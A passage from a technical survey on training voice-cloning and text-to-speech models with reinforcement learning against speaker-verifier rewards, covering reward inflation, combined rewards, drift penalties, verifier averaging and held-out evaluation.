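*FlexiVoice* compares the two kinds of reward, though for a different purpose. Its system has to clone a voice while following an instruction such as "speak in a happy voice", even if the reference recording sounds sad. Starting from the same model, the paper runs GRPO with an emotion reward and either CAM++'s accept-or-reject decision or a continuous similarity score from a fine-tuned WavLM-large. Results improved significantly with the accept-or-reject decision, but stayed about the same or got worse with the continuous score.

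The developers blame the WavLM embedding's sensitivity to pitch and emotion, which gives expressive clips a low similarity reward even when they earn a high emotion reward. An expressive clip still passes an accept-or-reject check as long as the speaker is recognisable. This explanation is plausible, but the two runs used different verifiers as well as different kinds of reward, so either difference could explain the result.

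The comparison also doesn't show whether a pass-or-fail reward reduces inflation, because the developers checked speaker identity with CAM++, the same model that had supplied the reward. In English, with a neutral reference recording, CAM++ accepted 99.2% of clips before post-training and 91.0% after all three stages, while accuracy on the requested emotion rose from 58.8% to 89.4%. The developers regard the lower acceptance rate as a tradeoff for changing the emotion.

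### Combining similarity with other rewards

Wang and colleagues saw FlowTTS-GRPO raise single rewards at the expense of other qualities, so they combined three:

$$R = \lambda_1 \frac{R_{\mathrm{sim}}}{\operatorname{std}(R_{\mathrm{sim}})} + \lambda_2 \frac{R_{\mathrm{asr}}}{\operatorname{std}(R_{\mathrm{asr}})} + \lambda_3 \frac{R_{\mathrm{mos}}}{\operatorname{std}(R_{\mathrm{mos}})}$$

The reward combines similarity, intelligibility and predicted audio quality, each rescaled to have the same spread. Raising the quality weight $\lambda_3$ from 0.2 to 1.0 made quality improve faster but similarity improve more slowly. The chosen value was 0.4, with the other two weights at 1.

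*FlowSE-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in speech enhancement, where a model removes noise from a recording. Rewarding similarity alone raised the similarity score from 88.9 to just above 91.2 out of 100, but lowered predicted audio quality. A combined reward raised similarity less, to 90.4, but also raised predicted quality from 3.37 to 3.55. Finding the weights for the combined reward took several trial runs.

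A weighted sum still lets a high similarity score make up for a misread word. Suppose that only the clip at 0.80, of the four candidates above, misreads the text. If a correct reading counts as 1 and a misreading as 0, and both rewards are standardised and weighted equally, the misread clip totals −0.35. The correct clip at 0.70 totals −0.81, so training favours the misread clip over the correct one at 0.70.

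The *AuK Technical Report* prevents this by standardising the content reward over all candidates, but similarity only among those with no content errors. In the example, if the misread clip gets no similarity credit, its total falls to −1.73, the lowest of the four. The system can then no longer offset wrong words with higher similarity. However, similarity feedback shrinks when few candidates are correct, and the verifier's errors still affect the ranking of the correct ones.

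#### Why the verifier's errors remain

Adding a reward for another quality doesn't correct the similarity reward. In the earlier model, the verifier's score is $q + e$, likeness plus error. Suppose the system keeps the best of eight candidates on $q + e + t$, where $t$ rewards something unrelated, such as correct pronunciation, and varies as much as the verifier's score. The rise in SIM shrinks from 0.071 to 0.050, and the rise in likeness from 0.026 to 0.018. Likeness still accounts for 36% of the rise in SIM, because the new reward reduces the gains in likeness and error by the same proportion.

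A quality reward can help if it penalises the error that raises SIM. For example, a reward for clean audio discourages a system from raising its SIM by copying hiss. It does not discourage changes that are too faint for the quality model to detect or that also raise the quality score.

*GROW* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on how much a second reward restrains SIM. It compares training DiTAR, a speech generator, with a similarity reward alone and with an added intelligibility reward. Averaged over three test sets, SIM rose by 0.043 with the similarity reward alone and by 0.039 with both. If the verifier's errors inflated the first gain, the second reward probably left most of that inflation in place. The experiment can't show how much inflation there was, because WavLM-large was used to compute both the similarity reward and the reported SIM.

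#### When a similarity reward destabilises training

In the GROW experiment, the similarity reward alone also lowered the word error rate, by 0.25 percentage points. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, found the opposite effect in a Korean system based on LLaSA-1B. They first trained it by GRPO to read text accurately, which gave a character error rate of 2.20% but made the speech nearly monotone. They then added a similarity reward with a weight of 0.2 out of 1. Similarity scores rose, but the character error rate reached 42.63%, and the system often kept generating audio without ending the utterance.

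Shin and colleagues suspect that the system had partly "hacked" the training objective. Their study shows instability, but it doesn't show that SIM was inflated, because they don't report the similarity scores and their 27 listeners judged pitch and flow instead of likeness. The listeners preferred the version with the similarity reward to the monotone one, by 879 Elo points to 754, but both scored well below the original model's 1,150.

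The researchers had more success when they replaced the automatic rewards with human choices. In each round, they collected 200 pairs of clips in which a person had preferred one clip, and trained the model to produce clips like the preferred ones more often. The rating rose to 1,190 after the second round, then fell to 1,064 after the third. A developer could avoid the verifier's errors by collecting human choices about similarity. But the researchers didn't test this, and it would require new listeners in every round, whose choices might also reflect audio quality or mood.

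### Penalising drift from the original model

Most reinforcement learning for speech includes a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. In its standard form, training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new model and the original. The ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the original model's probability of producing clip $x$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the original.

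In the simple error model, a drift penalty doesn't change the share of the gain that is real. If $R = q + e$, and $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, the penalized solution raises average likeness by $\sigma_q^2/\beta$ and average error by $\sigma_e^2/\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ halves both, so the real share stays at 36%. The penalty helps when these assumptions fail, because keeping the output close to ordinary speech makes training less likely to reach unusual audio on which the verifier's errors are much larger. This argument for the penalty is theoretical, and the penalty also reduces the gain in likeness.

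GROW uses a related penalty on differences between the denoising steps of the new and original models. The table shows how the penalty's strength affected the results, averaged over the three test sets.

| Penalty strength | Change in SIM | Fall in word error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.003 | 0.13 |
| 0.025 | +0.039 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | +0.030 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | +0.020 | 0.36 |
| 1 | +0.004 | 0.07 |

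With no penalty, SIM didn't rise. Yang, Tan and colleagues explain that their update rule pushes the model away from below-average clips, and this push can grow without limit unless restrained. Above 0.025, stronger penalties produced smaller gains in SIM. Without a held-out score, it's impossible to tell how much of the lost gain was real likeness and how much was scoring error. Rescoring each run's clips with a verifier such as ResNet34 would help.

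Drift penalties have also prevented obvious failures. In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, the average output more than doubled in length within a few thousand steps when there was no penalty, whereas the chosen model trained with one produced output about as long as the original model's. However, *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) reports that some runs deteriorated rapidly after 1,500 steps despite a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. Neither result involved a similarity reward.

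The right strength for the divergence penalty can change during training, so AuK sets a target divergence and adjusts the penalty's coefficient to stay near it. The coefficient starts at 0.12 and can move between 0.08 and 0.5.

### Stopping when a second verifier's score stalls

The training reward can keep rising after real speaker similarity has stopped improving, so it is a poor guide to when to stop training. A developer can use a second verifier, B, to score speech generated from a fixed set of validation prompts at regular intervals. If the score from the training verifier, A, keeps rising after B's has levelled off, further training is probably exploiting errors specific to A. This check offers little protection against errors that A and B share, and it may end training too early if B misses a real improvement.

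Each check also needs enough prompts. With 200 prompts and the earlier example's standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.0035, so a rise of 0.004 between two checks could easily be noise. The developer should wait for several flat checks before stopping.

The validation prompts should be separate from the final test prompts. *RAWD-TTS* chooses checkpoints by the training reward on the same 500 Russian prompts for which it reports results, which makes the selected checkpoint's result harder to trust. It also reports results for the last checkpoint, which was not selected this way, so readers can see what difference the selection made.

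### Averaging several verifiers

Averaging the scores of several verifiers cancels some of the errors peculiar to each. If $k$ verifiers have errors of equal size $\sigma_e$, and any two of them have errors with correlation $\rho$, the error in their average has variance

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

The part that depends on $\rho$ does not disappear as $k$ grows. With the earlier spreads of 0.03 for likeness and 0.04 for error, the real share of a best-of-eight gain would be:

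| Verifiers averaged | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 53% | 43% |
| 3 | 63% | 46% |
| 5 | 74% | 48% |
| No limit | 100% | 53% |

Two or three verifiers trained on different data with different losses would limit inflation better than five similar ones. Their scores need rescaling before they are combined, or the verifier with the widest spread will dominate. Each extra verifier also slows training because it has to score every candidate.

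These figures come from reasoning rather than experiment. The nearest speech example is DMOSpeech, which trains against a verifier that approximates the average of two teacher verifiers. Listeners found the resulting voices closer to the target speaker's, but DMOSpeech did not compare this verifier with either teacher alone, so the benefit of averaging is unknown.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

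Another approach is to improve the reward model. *RRPO* does this for emotion. It builds on DiffRO, which passes gradients from a reward model to the speech generator. When an ordinary emotion classifier supplied the reward, the generator learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the reward but made the speech sound worse.

The researchers fine-tuned the classifier in three ways. They softened its training labels so that it would be less certain, mixed pieces of different recordings so that its scores would change more gradually, and trained it to withstand small changes chosen to mislead it. For the last step, they shifted the classifier's internal representation $h$ of a recording by

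$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_h L}{\lVert \nabla_h L \rVert}$$

which is a step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss $L$. They then trained it to classify the shifted version correctly.

| System | Emotion (1–5) | Naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on emotional speech | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
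| DiffRO, ordinary reward model | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO, hardened reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Encouragingly, human listeners rated the hardened version highest on both measures. However, the intervals for DiffRO and RRPO overlap slightly on emotion, and all the training speech came from one man. The hardening also required 10,000 recordings with human emotion labels, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the method could work for speaker identity but did not test this.

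Developers could train a speaker verifier on noisy, filtered and shortened copies of each recording, so that a speech generator earns less reward for copying the features these changes affect. This could reduce errors that many verifiers share, but it would require more training and might make the verifier somewhat less accurate.

A simpler change would be to compute the reward against a different recording of the target speaker, as suggested earlier for evaluation, so that copying the prompt would add little to the reward. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) shows that the choice of recording can affect the score. Before post-training, its system's clips scored 58.0 out of 100 against the prompt and 52.2 against another recording of the same speaker. Using the second score as a reward is an untested idea, and it requires at least two recordings of every speaker used in training.

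### Keeping one verifier for the final test

A verifier is no longer held out once its score has been averaged into the reward or used to decide when to stop training. A stopping rule gives it less influence than averaging does, but still biases the result, as choosing a checkpoint by listeners' ratings does. If verifier B's scores are used to choose the best of eight equally good checkpoints, and each average score has an independent error of 0.0035, the chosen checkpoint will look about 0.005 better than it is, which is more than the whole English gain in *Seed-TTS*. Scoring it on new prompts removes this sampling error, but not the bias towards checkpoints that happen to score well because of B's particular flaws.

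A developer who trains against verifier A and uses verifier B to decide when to stop needs to run the final test with a verifier C whose training data and loss differ from those of both A and B. Few public verifiers differ this much, so it helps to choose C before deciding how many others to put in the reward.

The Japanese pronunciation study follows this pattern with speech recognisers. One recogniser supplied the reward, and the researchers used it with a second one to choose a checkpoint on 20% of the test sentences. They reported results on the other 80%, adding a third recogniser not used in training or selection. Errors in reading the target characters fell by 33% when measured with the reward recogniser and by 31% with the third, so little of that gain was specific to the reward.

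Verifier C is held out only as long as its results don't influence the system. If a developer sees a disappointing score from C, changes the reward weights and trains again, they have used C to help select the new version, and the next final test needs a different verifier.
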